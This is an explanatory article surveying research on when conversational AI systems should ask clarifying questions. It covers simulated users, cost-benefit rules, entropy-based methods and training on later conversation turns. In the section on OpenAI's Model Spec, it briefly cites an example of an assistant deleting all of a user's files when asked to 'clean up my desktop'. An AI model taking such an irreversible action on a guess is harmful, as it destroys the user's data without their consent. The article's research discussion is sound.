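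The 2% probably leaves out some useful questions. Shaikh and colleagues counted requests for additional information separately, and "What day?" could fall into either category. Their annotators often disagreed about this boundary at first. The gap between users and assistants was much wider for these requests. Users made 15.6 times as many as assistants in the model logs, but only 1.7 times as many in MultiWOZ. The percentages are also rough, because GPT-4o-mini labelled the data and its accuracy test included only seven clarifications.

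The models differed more clearly from human assistants in other ways. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the humans. Users corrected or restated their requests in about 23% of turns with models and 7% with people. The tasks differed between the datasets, so the models' failure to ask clarifying questions may explain only part of these differences.

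Shaikh and colleagues tested whether models ask when they should, using requests that their forecaster flagged as likely to need correction or clarification. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a clarifying question for only about 2 to 3% of these requests on average. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes requests that need no question, the models took the right action 23% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was able to ask but normally didn't, and it reached 54% with an added instruction to ask whenever the forecaster flagged a request.

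Some newer models still ask few questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on instructions to place pieces that were easy to confuse. When the models asked questions, they almost always named the confusable piece. How often they asked varied by model, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked so rarely that it was unclear whether they were reliably identifying the ambiguous instructions.

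People's questions are also an unreliable guide to what a model needs to know. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) studied CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another draws it. They measured a small drawing network's uncertainty at each turn and tried to predict from it when the human drawers had asked for clarification. The average precision, which is high when the turns with questions rank first, was 0.188, compared with 0.142 for a random baseline. Only uncertainty about which picture to place helped. A larger model's uncertainty might match people's better.

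The human drawers weren't consistent either. In 2,274 games, the opening instruction mentioned a picture without giving its size. The drawer asked a clarifying question in 23% of these games, and 27% of those questions were about size, so drawers asked for the missing size in only about 6% of the games. When the location was missing, they asked for it in about 24% of games. Some may have hoped the detail would come later, and others may have been happy to guess.

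An earlier model trained directly on people's decisions to ask reached an average precision of only 0.35. Testoni and Fernández instead had their network ask when its own uncertainty was high, and it reproduced the scenes significantly better than a version that followed the model of human decisions.

### Training a simulated user

The user turns that a booking bot should not copy are good training examples for a simulated user, a model that plays the traveller so that the bot can practise without people. The trainer reverses the mask so that only user turns count towards the loss. The three pairs from the Springfield log then need no changes. "No, Missouri, and on Friday" is what a simulated traveller should say after the bot books Springfield, Illinois. Naous and colleagues also add a target at the end of each conversation, a special token that means the user has left.

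The model also gets a short summary of what the user wants. The summary steers the simulation towards a particular task, but if it is fully detailed, the model just repeats the details. It therefore gives a general goal and leaves the specifics to the model. This is awkward for a booking bot, because the trainer needs a fixed destination to check the booking. The summary then has to name Missouri, but the simulated traveller should not mention it at the start every time.

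The more common method is to prompt an assistant to play a user. The table compares GPT-4o in that role with the 8-billion-parameter user model and, where possible, with real users. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | User model | Real users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Word overlap with the summary of the goal | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
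| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original goal | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

One test checks whether a simulated user stays in role. The simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o often gave one, though a real user who knew the answer probably wouldn't have asked. This matters for training a bot to ask clarifying questions, because a simulated traveller should be able to answer "Which Springfield?" but shouldn't know which airlines fly there. A stronger assistant doesn't necessarily simulate users better, since GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of these six measures.

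The choice of simulator also affects an assistant's measured performance. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when the user model did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, though some of the drop could come from flaws in the simulator. The user model revealed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and was far more likely to add demands of its own (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users also leave out information and add demands, but nobody checked whether they do so this often on these tasks.

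*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) has since applied similar training to models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Simulated users still tend to behave like one generic person. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) partly blame the summary, because a goal like "book a flight" doesn't indicate whether this traveller is terse, forgetful or quick to complain. They added a description of the user's behaviour and repeatedly revised the whole summary by comparing simulated conversations with the real one. After ten rounds, a judge model's rating of how faithfully the simulator reproduced the user had risen from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10. Even with this improvement, a bot that practises only on simulated travellers may be unprepared for many real ones.

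## Deciding when a question is worth asking

A bot can practise asking "Which Springfield?" with a simulated traveller, but it still has to learn when to ask. A person who typed "Springfield, Missouri, on Friday" gains nothing from the question, and even someone who left out the state may prefer a good guess to another turn. Li and colleagues treated this as a trade-off in their 2016 paper on asking questions, in which a bot earns a reward for a correct answer and receives a penalty for asking a question.

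### Three reasons to ask

Li and colleagues started from three ways a bot can fail to answer. It may not understand the wording, it may have the facts but not work out which ones matter, or it may lack a fact. The other speaker could help with any of these, so the researchers built a simulator with tasks for each.

In the simulator, a program plays a teacher who asks the bot about films. The questions come from WikiMovies, a set of roughly 100,000 questions, and the bot receives the relevant entries from a film database before each one. The program also adds five unrelated question-and-answer pairs to every dialogue, which makes the useful information harder to find.

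The simulator makes the question unclear by misspelling words, as in "Which movvie did Tom Hanks sttar in?" The misspellings in the test differ from those in training, so the bot can't learn them in advance. The bot can ask "What do you mean?", and the teacher rephrases the question without the mistakes. In a variant of this task, the bot proposes a reading ("Do you mean which film did Tom Hanks appear in?") and the teacher confirms or rejects it.

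In the reasoning tasks, the bot has every fact it needs. It can ask the teacher which fact is relevant or whether a particular one is. In the knowledge tasks, the simulator hides facts from the bot, such as everything about *Forrest Gump* when that film is the answer. The bot can say that it doesn't know and ask for the answer. The teacher supplies it, moves on to other questions and later repeats the original one, so the bot has to connect the question with an answer given much earlier in the conversation.

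Only the questions about wording are strictly clarifying questions. In the other tasks, the bot knows what the teacher wants but can't provide it. The Springfield request falls in between, because its wording is easy to understand but the bot doesn't know what the user wants. The distinction doesn't affect the trade-off, which depends only on how much the reply improves the answer.

### What the questions were worth

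Li and colleagues first compared bots that had no choice about asking. They generated three sets of training dialogues: one in which the bot always answered at once, one in which it always asked a question first, and an equal mix of the two. Half of the bot's answers were wrong, and they trained the bots to imitate only the correct ones.

The bots were memory networks, which search stored text, here the film facts and the earlier conversation, for sentences relevant to the current question. The better version represented each word partly by the words around it, which helped with unfamiliar words. The table shows its accuracy on three of the nine tasks. Each figure is the best of ten runs, so small differences may not mean much.

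| Task and test condition | Trained never to ask | Trained always to ask | Trained on the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelled question, answering at once | 0.754 | 0.640 | 0.751 |
| Misspelled question, asking for a paraphrase first | 0.726 | 0.889 | 0.846 |
| Relevant fact unclear, answering at once | 0.883 | 0.716 | 0.870 |
| Relevant fact unclear, asking for it first | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
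| Answer hidden, answering at once | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Answer hidden, asking for it first | 0.120 | 0.885 | 0.852 |

Asking helped most when the bot had also asked during training. But a bot trained always to ask scored only 0.640 when it had to answer a misspelled question immediately, well below the 0.754 of the bot that had never asked anything. Li and colleagues compare it to a student who depends on the teacher's help and then struggles in an exam. This matters for an assistant because some users will ignore its questions. The mixed training largely avoids the problem, but it lowers the score by about four points when the bot can ask for a paraphrase.

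The opposite mismatch also did some harm. The bot that had never asked questions during training scored 0.726 after getting a correctly spelled paraphrase, slightly less than without one. The paraphrase contained everything the bot needed, but it had not been trained on conversations of that form.

Asking a question also doesn't help a bot that can't use the reply. The plain memory network, which doesn't use neighbouring words, stayed below 0.01 on the hidden-answer task even after the teacher told it the answer.

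To check the results on real language, Li and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with crowdworkers in two of the tasks and collected about 10,000 training dialogues for each. The bot's questions still followed a fixed form, but the workers wrote the teacher's questions and replies. In one dialogue, the bot asked whether a fact about a film's cast was relevant, and the worker explained that the question was about who wrote the film.

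With the context-based network, asking raised accuracy from 0.712 to 0.774 when the bot was checking whether a fact was relevant (knowledge verification), and from 0.308 to 0.797 when it lacked the fact. Once again, the bots trained to always ask did worse than the others when they could not ask, scoring 0.679 and 0.137 on the two tasks. Training on the crowdworkers' dialogues also gave better results than training on more than ten times as many simulated ones. The gap was wider for checking a fact (0.774 against 0.714) than for a missing fact (0.797 against 0.788).

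Asking a question gained 6 points in one task and 49 in the other. Whether either gain justifies asking depends on how much users mind answering.

### The price of a question

In a further experiment, one network decided whether the bot should ask a question, and others gave the final answer. Li and colleagues trained them with REINFORCE and a learned baseline, starting with the answering networks alone because this worked better. The bot could ask at most one question, of a type fixed by the task. Its total reward depended on the final answer and on a penalty $c$ for asking, which stands for the user's patience.

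| | Bot asks | Bot does not ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer correct | $1 - c$ | $1$ |
| Final answer wrong | $-1 - c$ | $-1$ |

Let $p_0$ be the chance of a correct answer without the question and $p_1$ the chance with it. Without asking, the bot expects a reward of $p_0 - (1 - p_0) = 2p_0 - 1$. If it asks, it expects $2p_1 - 1 - c$. Asking is better when

$$c < 2(p_1 - p_0)$$

This rule follows directly from the rewards Li and colleagues use, though they don't state it. Combining it with the published accuracies of their mixed-training bots gives the highest penalty for asking at which each type of question would be worth asking. These thresholds are not results from the paper.

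| Question | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Highest worthwhile cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposing a reading of a misspelled question | 0.740 | 0.789 | 0.10 |
| Asking for a paraphrase | 0.751 | 0.846 | 0.19 |
| Asking for the relevant fact | 0.870 | 0.985 | 0.23 |
| Asking for a single missing fact | 0.298 | 0.886 | 1.18 |
| Asking for a hidden answer | below 0.01 | 0.852 | about 1.7 |

A right answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one on this scale, so asking for a paraphrase is worthwhile only if it bothers the user less than about a tenth as much as a wrong answer would. Asking for a hidden answer is worthwhile almost regardless of how much it bothers the user. No question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is above 2, because $p_1 - p_0$ is never more than 1.

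Whether a bot should ask a question depends on how much the reply would help, as well as on the bot's confidence. A bot that is 30% likely to be right shouldn't ask if the reply would leave it at 30%. Li and colleagues give this as a reason not to ask, noting that some questions are so hard that clarification is unlikely to help.

In the Springfield example, suppose 60% of travellers mean Illinois and the bot always books correctly once it knows the state. Then $p_0$ is 0.6, $p_1$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.8. If 95% mean Illinois, the threshold drops to 0.1, and a slightly impatient traveller would rather the bot guessed. The 2 in the rule is the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. If a wrong ticket is non-refundable and scores −9 instead of −1, the difference is 10, and the threshold for the 95% case rises to 0.5. A bot that buys tickets should therefore respond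 differently to the same request than one that only looks up flight times.

Li and colleagues varied the penalty for asking a question from 0 to 2 for three kinds of "student". The good student had all the facts and correctly spelled questions. The poor student always had the flaw the task was about, and the medium student had it half the time. They report results for two tasks, one in which the bot proposes a reading of a misspelled question and one with a hidden answer.

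On the misspelling task, the good student did not need to ask because it already understood the question. On the hidden-answer task, even the good student asked when the penalty for asking was low, since the teacher's reply revealed the answer. The poor student always asked when the penalty was low and asked less as it rose. Good students stopped asking first, as the rule predicts, because they had the least to gain. The other students' accuracy fell as they asked less. The bots learned to respond sensibly to the penalty, although Li and colleagues kept only the best of five runs for each task.

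### Estimating the gain before asking

The simulator gave the bot thousands of dialogues in which to learn what a question was worth. A present-day assistant gets requests of every kind and has to estimate the gain from each question before it asks. Decision theory has a standard formula for this, the expected value of information. It compares the best response the bot can give now with the best it could give after each possible reply:

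$$V(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid x, q)\, \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid x, q, a] \;-\; \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid x]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is a possible reply and $U(y)$ is the reward for response $y$. Since 60% of travellers mean Illinois, booking Illinois without asking earns $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average. After the reply, the bot earns 1 whichever state the traveller names, so the question is worth $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, the same as the threshold from the cost rule. A question whose reply would not change the booking is worth nothing, however uncertain the bot is about the reply. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) used a neural estimate of this kind of value to rank clarification questions.

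The formula needs a list of possible replies, their probabilities and a reward for every response. None of these is given in open conversation, so more recent methods estimate only part of the formula.

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, focus on how likely each possible meaning of a request is. They point out that an ambiguous request often has one dominant meaning. "She's from Boston" usually doesn't refer to Boston, Georgia, so asking which Boston would waste a turn. They also distinguish between a model being unsure because it lacks knowledge and being unsure because the request is ambiguous. A reply from the user only helps in the second case.

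Their method, INTENT-SIM, has the model play both sides of a short exchange. The model writes a clarifying question for the request and then generates ten replies that a user might give. A second model, which judges whether one text implies another, groups the replies that mean the same thing. The share of replies in each group serves as the probability of that meaning, and the entropy of these shares is the uncertainty score:

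$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

In one example, the model is asked to translate a sentence containing the word "trunk". Of the simulated replies, 60% mean the back of a car and 40% mean a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.67 with natural logarithms. In another example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. Here 80% of the replies mean awards she won and 20% mean nominations, so the entropy is 0.50. The model would therefore ask about the trunk first. If every reply meant the same thing, the entropy would be zero and the model would answer without asking.

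Zhang and Choi tested the method on answering ambiguous questions, translating, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used GPT-3 and two LLaMA-2 chat models, all now old. To isolate the decision to ask, they supplied good clarifying questions and replies generated from the known meanings of each request.

Asking for clarification on every input raised GPT-3's question-answering accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8% when the intended meanings came from the original annotators' answers, which favored common meanings. When every possible meaning counted equally, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8%. This gain was nearly twice as large because the model could no longer rely on the most common meaning. Clarification made the LLaMA-2 models worse at translation, lowering accuracy from 50.0% to 43.2% for the smaller model and 40.9% for the larger. Zhang and Choi attribute this to the models'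 weak translation ability. Under the cost rule, $p_1$ was lower than $p_0$, so asking was not worthwhile even at zero cost.

Predicting which requests would benefit from clarification proved difficult. INTENT-SIM scored between 0.50 and 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was the best of four methods in four of the six combinations of model and task. Another method, which measured how much the model's answers varied without any clarifying question, came close behind in several cases. When GPT-3 was answering questions, clarifying the 30% of requests that either method ranked most in need of it captured 49% of the gain from asking every time, compared with 30% for requests picked at random.

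Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes. A 60/40 split has the same entropy whether the choice is about a non-refundable ticket or the font on a receipt. The simulated replies also depend on the model's assumptions about its users. If the model wrongly assumes that nearly everyone who types "Springfield" means Illinois, nearly all its simulated travellers will say Illinois, and the entropy will be too low to trigger a question.

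In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025), the model generates possible solutions instead of possible replies. If the user requests a function that searches a list, the model writes several programs that fit the request, some returning the item's position and others returning true or false. It also writes several candidate questions and works out the answer each program implies. The best question is the one whose answer would reveal the most about which program the user wants, after subtracting a penalty for asking.

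If each solution gives exactly one answer to a question and all the solutions are equally likely, the question's expected information is the entropy of its answers. Suppose the model considers four bookings for the Springfield request: Illinois on Thursday, Illinois on Friday, Missouri on Friday and Massachusetts on Friday. "Is it on Thursday?" separates one booking from the other three and gives 0.81 bits. "Is it Illinois?" splits the bookings evenly and gives 1 bit. "Which state?" has three possible answers and gives 1.5 bits. Questions with more possible answers can give more information, but Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that open questions also require more thought from the user.

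In a guessing game about animals, the method beat asking the model directly for a good question, though by less with GPT-4o-mini than with the weaker GPT-3.5. It also produced more accurate programs in coding tasks after four questions. The researchers suspect that models write poor questions partly because their training text contains few clarifying questions, and suggest using the method to create better examples for fine-tuning.

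Treating all solutions as equally likely worked better in the guessing game than using the model's own probabilities, but it is a risky way to decide whether to ask at all. If 95% of travellers mean Illinois, counting each state equally makes the question look far more useful than it is. Kobalczyk and colleagues used the method only to choose between questions, which they treated as equally burdensome, and left open how to recognise an ambiguous request or when to stop asking. A developer could use their method to choose a question, then decide whether to ask it by estimating how common each meaning is and how much harm a mistake would do.

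### Hedging and stating an assumption

Besides asking or guessing, an uncertain bot can hedge by covering several cases in one answer, for example by listing flights to every Springfield. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues compared these strategies in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They treated up to three questions as clarifying and more than three as interrogation.

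A language model judged that more than 23% of 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, left out something so important that a good answer would be difficult. One user, for instance, wanted places to park near 72nd Street. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly, though it asked a question or hedged somewhat more often when more information was missing.

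In the main experiment, a simulated user asks GPT-4 to recommend films. The user has up to four requirements but mentions only some of them. If GPT-4 recommends films, the conversation ends and the score is the average share of requirements that each film meets. If it asks questions, the user answers them and GPT-4 then makes its recommendations.

Asking a clarifying question earned nothing in the first turn but did much better by the second, especially when the user had mentioned at most one requirement. Hedging earned less than a direct answer because many of the films on a hedged list suited other users. Clarifying questions were the shortest first responses. When the request left out the most, direct answers were the longest, because GPT-4 padded them with explanations and extra recommendations.

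This comparison favours asking in several ways. Averaging over the list penalises a hedge even if it includes the right film, though a user who spots that film may not mind the rest. The penalty for a question was its length in words, which leaves out the user's effort in replying. The simulated users always answered, and truthfully, but Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that some real users would leave. But they also note that their simulated users couldn't elaborate on a requirement they had already mentioned, as a real person could, so the experiment may undervalue some questions.

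Herlihy and colleagues suggest that the usual training partly causes GPT-4's habits. Annotators compare single responses, and any answer can look more helpful than a question whose benefit comes a turn later. Telling GPT-4 to ask only when something important was missing improved the recommendations for vague requests. But for the vaguest ones, it often made GPT-4 over-ask, with more than three questions at once.

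They also tried to learn the right strategy from past conversations. For a new request, the system finds the five most similar earlier ones, averages the score each strategy earned on them, and picks the strategy with the highest average. This method estimates a question's value from its results, without measuring the model's uncertainty, and it did slightly better than the instruction. However, the researchers could run every strategy on every simulated request, whereas a real conversation log shows only what happened after the response the bot actually gave. If the bot rarely asked questions, the log provides few scores for that strategy.

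Their categories don't include a response that makes one guess and states it, such as "I've assumed you mean Springfield, Illinois. Is that wrong?" Only people whose case doesn't fit need to reply to this, whereas everyone has to answer a clarifying question. Suppose correcting the bot takes effort $r$, including undoing whatever it has done, and everyone who needs to correct it does so. The expected effort is then $(1 - p_0)r$, compared with $c$ for a clarifying question. If 60% of travellers mean Illinois, asking is better only if a correction takes more than 2.5 times as much effort as answering a question.

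Stating an assumption instead of asking a question is a good choice when the user wants a list of flights, because a correction takes only a few words. It is a poor choice for a non-refundable ticket, unless the bot states the assumption and waits for a reply before paying. It also fails when users don't notice the assumption or can't tell that it is wrong. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a contract may not realise that the bot assumed the wrong country's law.

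### The rules OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, combines asking with stated assumptions. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a guideline from the February 2025 version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." In that October's version, OpenAI (2025) says the assistant should reduce the risk of pursuing the wrong goal by considering which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and asking where appropriate. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user types "clean up my desktop".

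Deleting files is a case where a wrong guess does far more harm than a question. OpenAI otherwise leans towards fewer questions from agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an agent should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects, for example by minimizing irreversible actions and preferring steps it can undo. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a wrong guess is easy to correct when the action is easy to reverse.

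OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. It can therefore skip asking about those priorities, and the person can correct any that have changed.

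None of these rules sets a threshold for how likely or how serious a mistake must be before the model should ask. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in practice and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in hard cases. A request that 60% of users mean one way and 40% another is a hard case. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

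## Choosing questions by the conversations they lead to

Rules like OpenAI's leave the hard cases to training, but ordinary preference data is poorly suited to those cases. Raters compare single next turns without seeing the conversation each would lead to. Herlihy and colleagues gave this as part of the reason GPT-4 tends to answer vague requests directly.

Suppose ten raters compare a booking to Springfield, Illinois, with the question "Which Springfield, and what day?" Six have Illinois in mind and will probably prefer the booking, while the four who have Missouri in mind prefer the question, so the booking gets the majority label. But if the raters had continued both conversations, the question would have sent all ten to the right state and the booking only six. The vote measures how many people like the next turn, not how many end up with what they wanted.

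Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also speculate that this is why assistants so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, offer some support for this explanation by citing research in which reinforcement learning from human feedback was associated with fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions.

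*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One response was a complete program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested, and another asked about the user's preferences. A judge model that scored each response in isolation rated the program as more helpful, but only the conversation with the questions ended in working code.

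### Labels from the end of the conversation

Zhang and colleagues propose labeling a clarifying question only after the user has answered it and seen the system's final reply. They tested this on short factual questions that people typed into Google. Annotators supplied the answers, which often differ because people read the same question differently.

The model first has to learn to write clarifying questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 a request with a set of plausible answers, and GPT-4 wrote a question to find out which answer the user wanted, along with the user's reply for each one. For "where were the olympic games held in greece", the plausible answers were Olympia and Athens, and GPT-4 asked whether the user meant the ancient or the modern Games. Half of the answer sets came from human annotators. The other half came from Llama 2, sampled 20 times per request, because the requests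 that are ambiguous to a model may differ from those that are ambiguous to people. Each half yielded 4,400 clarifying questions.

Some of the ambiguities in the second half of the training data are not real. For example, Llama 2 gave both sides as the winner of the war between the Red Army and the White Army, so GPT-4 asked whether the user meant the Russian Civil War or a specific battle. Still, training on both halves worked better than training on the human half alone, especially for Llama 2.

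After fine-tuning on these examples, the model writes six candidate questions for each new request. The researchers then simulate one user for each annotated answer. Each simulated user knows which answer it expects and replies to the question accordingly, and a separate model uses the reply to give a final answer. The score of a question $q$ is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected:

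$$s(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i(q) = y_i\big]$$

Here $k$ is the number of simulated users, $y_i$ is the answer user $i$ expects, and $\hat{y}_i(q)$ is the answer user $i$ receives. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. A direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies immediately. If a direct answer and a question tie, the direct answer wins because it saves a turn.

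Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two users who both ask "Who is the highest paid football player?" One expects the soccer player Cristiano Ronaldo, and the other expects Joe Burrow of the National Football League (NFL).

| First response | Soccer fan receives | NFL fan receives | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers "Cristiano Ronaldo" | Ronaldo | Ronaldo | 0.5 |
| Answers "Joe Burrow" | Burrow | Burrow | 0.5 |
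| Asks which sport the user means | Ronaldo | Burrow | 1 |
| Asks about the time period | Ronaldo | Ronaldo | 0.5 |

Asking about the time period doesn't help, because both users reply "currently" and the model still has to guess the sport. Asking about the sport therefore beats all three alternatives. Asking about the period ties with the direct answers and loses the tie-break. These comparisons become preference pairs for DPO. One pair trains the model to ask instead of guessing, another to ask the more useful question, and a third to answer directly when a question wouldn't help.

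### What the later labels were worth

Zhang and colleagues trained three base models and tested them on 1,960 questions. They scored the systems by F1, which compares each system's answers with the annotated ones. After a clarifying question, an answer counts only if the system gave it to the user who expected it. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Except for the selective systems, each model either always asks a clarifying question or never does.

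| Training | Share of requests that get a question | F1, all requests | F1, one annotated answer | F1, several answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answers | 0% | 0.248 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Fine-tuning on questions | 100% | 0.315 | 0.376 | 0.265 |
| Then DPO with a single-turn reward model | 100% | 0.309 | 0.362 | 0.267 |
| Then DPO with later-turn labels | 100% | 0.365 | 0.429 | 0.317 |
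| Selective, fine-tuning only | 40% | 0.282 | 0.353 | 0.235 |
| Selective, with later-turn labels | 57% | 0.291 | 0.352 | 0.251 |

The single-turn reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of individual responses. Using it to choose between questions made Llama 3 slightly worse, though it improved Llama 2 by 2.4 points and Gemma by 0.7. Later-turn labels improved all three models by between 5.0 and 6.9 points. Single-turn scores are therefore poor at picking out useful questions. Because every candidate was a question, the comparison doesn't measure how often these scores favour a guess over a question.

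In the right-hand columns, later-turn training raised F1 over direct answering by 12.5 points on requests with several answers, but also by 11.7 points on requests with only one, where there was nothing to disambiguate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general. Their examples suggest another reason, which is that the simulated user's replies reveal information about the answer. Asked how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia include, the Llama 2 version asked which islands the user meant. The simulated user replied that it meant all the islands and islets that make up the country, and the model then produced the annotated answer, "607 islands and islet", instead of 600. In another example, the model asked the user who had won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, and the reply, "The individuals who won", revealed that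 there was more than one winner.

A person who didn't know the answer couldn't have given either hint. The researchers discarded simulated replies that contained the expected answer, but this filter doesn't catch partial clues. The problem may affect training as well as testing, since only about 10% of the training requests had more than one distinct answer. Each of the others had a single simulated user, and a question could beat a wrong direct answer only if the reply somehow led the model to the right answer.

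### Deciding when to ask

A booking bot can't question everybody, so the selective systems matter more in practice than those that always ask. With later-turn labels, the selective Llama 3 asked a question for 57% of requests and scored 0.291. This is a poor result for that many questions. Suppose a developer kept the always-asking model and the direct-answering model, and tossed a weighted coin so that 57% of requests went to the first. The expected F1 would be $0.57 \times 0.365 + 0.43 \times 0.248 \approx 0.315$. The same calculation also favours the coin for Llama 2 and Gemma. (The published totals for direct answering are identical for those two models, which may be a copying error, so the Llama 3 comparison is the safer one.)

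The selective model was only a little better than chance at deciding when to ask. Zhang and colleagues counted a direct answer as the right choice when the request had one meaning and the model's direct answer was correct. The model made the right choice for 59.2% of requests, compared with 55.6% when choosing at random while asking the same number of questions. With Llama 2, the figures were 61.9% and 55.4%.

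Bad timing doesn't explain the whole shortfall, though. When the selective Llama 2 asked its questions at random times, F1 fell only from 0.243 to 0.234, whereas the coin toss between the two specialist models would give about 0.277. The selective model must also have written worse questions or worse direct answers than the specialists. One network had to learn both jobs. Combining jobs also lowered F1, from 0.365 to 0.346, when the researchers merged the always-asking Llama 3 with the model that gives the final answers.

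They also trained a separate Llama 2 classifier to decide when to ask. Its decisions matched people's labels of which requests were ambiguous 59.0% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the selective model, but it led to slightly lower F1 (0.239 against 0.243). This fits the rule from Li and colleagues' rewards that ambiguity alone doesn't justify asking.

The labels barely penalise asking a question. The tie-break favours answering only when a question gains nothing, so training favours the question however small its gain. The method also simulates one user per distinct answer, regardless of how common each meaning is. If 95% of travellers to Springfield mean Illinois, the method would still simulate one traveller for each state, and booking Illinois would score 0.5 while asking would score 1. A developer could fix both problems by weighting each simulated user by how common that meaning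 is and subtracting a penalty from each question's score. In Zhang and colleagues' original proposal, real annotators hold the conversations, so the data would reflect these frequencies without weighting if the annotators were typical users.

### Questions that make an ideal response likely

Factual questions have a correct answer to use as a reference, but requests for advice usually don't. STaR-GATE, a method from Andukuri and colleagues, instead uses a response written for a particular person. It involves three models. The Roleplayer plays a user with a written persona. The Oracle, GPT-4, reads the persona and writes an ideal response for that user. The Questioner, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, never sees the persona and has to learn about the user by asking. The researchers combined everyday requests with 110 personas to make 25,500 training and test cases.

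For each training case, the Questioner and the Roleplayer hold ten conversations of up to three turns. The method keeps the conversation $s$ that makes the Oracle's response $g$ most probable, given the request $t$:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s} \; \log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

The probability comes from the original, untrained Questioner. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the questions in the winning conversation and on a final response the Questioner wrote itself, masking the Roleplayer's replies. They repeat the process with the improved Questioner. The loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, but this is still reward-based training because the model learns from its own turns, which are selected using a score.

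After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of test cases. When a different model played the user, that figure fell to 65% with a smaller Mistral model and at most 62% with Gemma. Andukuri and colleagues think these models may simply be less capable Roleplayers, and recommend training with several Roleplayers.

Better questions account for only part of the 72%. The researchers also had the trained model ask the questions and the original model write the final response. These responses beat the ones the original model wrote after asking its own questions in at most 57% of comparisons, and by the third round the advantage had disappeared. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning to use the replies, which the original model did badly.

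The results were sensitive to what the model was trained to say after its questions. When Andukuri and colleagues fine-tuned only on questions, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking, and its win rate fell. When they fine-tuned on the Oracle's responses, the model began to invent personal details that the user had never mentioned. As in the travel agent example, it was imitating an expert that had information the model lacked. Training on the Questioner's own responses avoided both failures.

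A powerful Oracle may not be necessary. With Llama 3 8B in all three roles, the win rate after one round was 65%, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the Oracle.

The ideal responses are an odder standard than a correct answer. One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist who sails to calm herself and has been receiving enigmatic letters. When she asks how to prepare for a job interview, GPT-4's ideal response compares unexpected interview questions to the letters and recommends a relaxing routine by analogy with sailing. To make that response likely, the Questioner needs to learn about her hobbies and the letters. A real applicant might find those questions intrusive and might be just as happy with advice that didn't mention sailing. But the Roleplayer has a full biography to draw on and doesn't tire of answering. The method also never compares asking a question with answering immediately, so it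 teaches a model what to ask but not whether to ask.

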